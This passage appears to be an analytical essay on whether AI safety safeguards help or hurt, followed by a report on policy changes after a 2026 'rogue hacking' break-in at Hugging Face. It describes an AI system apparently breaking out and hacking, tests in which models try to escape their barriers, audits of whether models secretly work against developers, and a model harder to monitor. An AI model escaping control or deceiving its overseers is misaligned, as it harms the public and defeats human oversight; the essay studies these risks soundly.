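The first premise is much easier to doubt. An optimist can answer that safety may improve faster than AI becomes dangerous, so failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues offer three reasons against this. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse it is.

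These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they establish certainty only if AI keeps growing more powerful and the yearly risk doesn't fall towards zero. If the risk halved every year, for example, it would never add up to certainty. People could also stop making AI more powerful at some point, and safety would then need to be good enough only for that level of power.

Repair bears on the second premise, because people could put a net under the climber so that even a high fall did little harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing them out would take extraordinarily precise movements. This is true of harms that nobody can undo, but it overstates the difficulty of recovery. Maersk recovered from NotPetya by wiping its computers and reinstalling everything from clean copies,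 which took far less precision than reversing the damage to each one would have.

Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures to limit damage, unless these encourage people to build more powerful AI sooner. In their climbing analogy, they also grant that fixing handles to the cliff might be a good idea even if the handles let the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell. Backups that an attacker can't reach are more like a net, because they limit the damage without making the AI more capable.

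The argument's most doubtful feature is that it judges a policy by the first failure alone. Suppose that without safeguards an AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With safeguards it doesn't fail early, but there is a probability *p* that it later kills all 8 billion. If the early failure ended the danger for good, safeguards would save lives on average only if *p* were below 1 in 800,000. But people might keep developing AI after the early failure, which leaves a probability *s* of the same catastrophe. Safeguards then save lives on average if

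*p* < *s* + 1/800,000

The last term is tiny, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether an early disaster would reduce the later risk more than the safeguards would.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved, one should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They answer that later disasters may not be certain with AI, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated.

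An early disaster might shock governments into stopping dangerous projects, but it might also lead them to speed up military ones or fix only the flaw that caused the disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 killed nobody, and developers still changed how they work. This suggests that safety measures that reveal small failures, such as monitoring, can provide warnings without deaths. The climbing argument is strongest against measures that stop visible symptoms without fixing the cause, because they remove the warning while the danger remains.

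### What changed after the summer of 2026

OpenAI had already committed to stronger safeguards for Critical models. Under its Preparedness Framework, it should halt development of such a model until it has specified those safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar commitments to halt as a common feature of developers' policies. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it slowed the model's development. By 1 September it had judged its own safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. Such a threshold makes a company stop and do more safety work, but the company also decides when that work is enough.

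The break-in at Hugging Face led to larger changes in how OpenAI trains its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains frontier models without live internet access because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment or monitoring alone. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. OpenAI also monitors most uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% in extra computing.

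OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is much faster than before, but it shortens only the time between the order and the stop. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests.

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally these would be safety cases: detailed arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

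Outsiders will check some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's models, training data and staff. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements help fulfil a promise OpenAI made in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

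Most of these changes are company policies, which companies can reverse. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The changes also make failures less likely but don't help hospitals or schools recover from them. Governments and the organisations themselves are responsible for improving recovery. Financial regulators, for example, ask banks to be able to rebuild their systems from nothing.

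California is trying to use existing law to force changes. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

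*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). These demands matter more than the penalties because a court could impose both before anyone suffers irreparable harm, whereas damages for a catastrophe would come too late and might exceed what the company owns.

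In a post reported on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that common safety standards should limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding.

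They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the figures come from the company's internal code.

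For the first limit, OpenAI would also require evidence that people can still monitor the model. That criterion bears more directly on recoverability than perplexity does, since people can't repair damage they haven't noticed. It would also be hard for OpenAI to meet, because its tests found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
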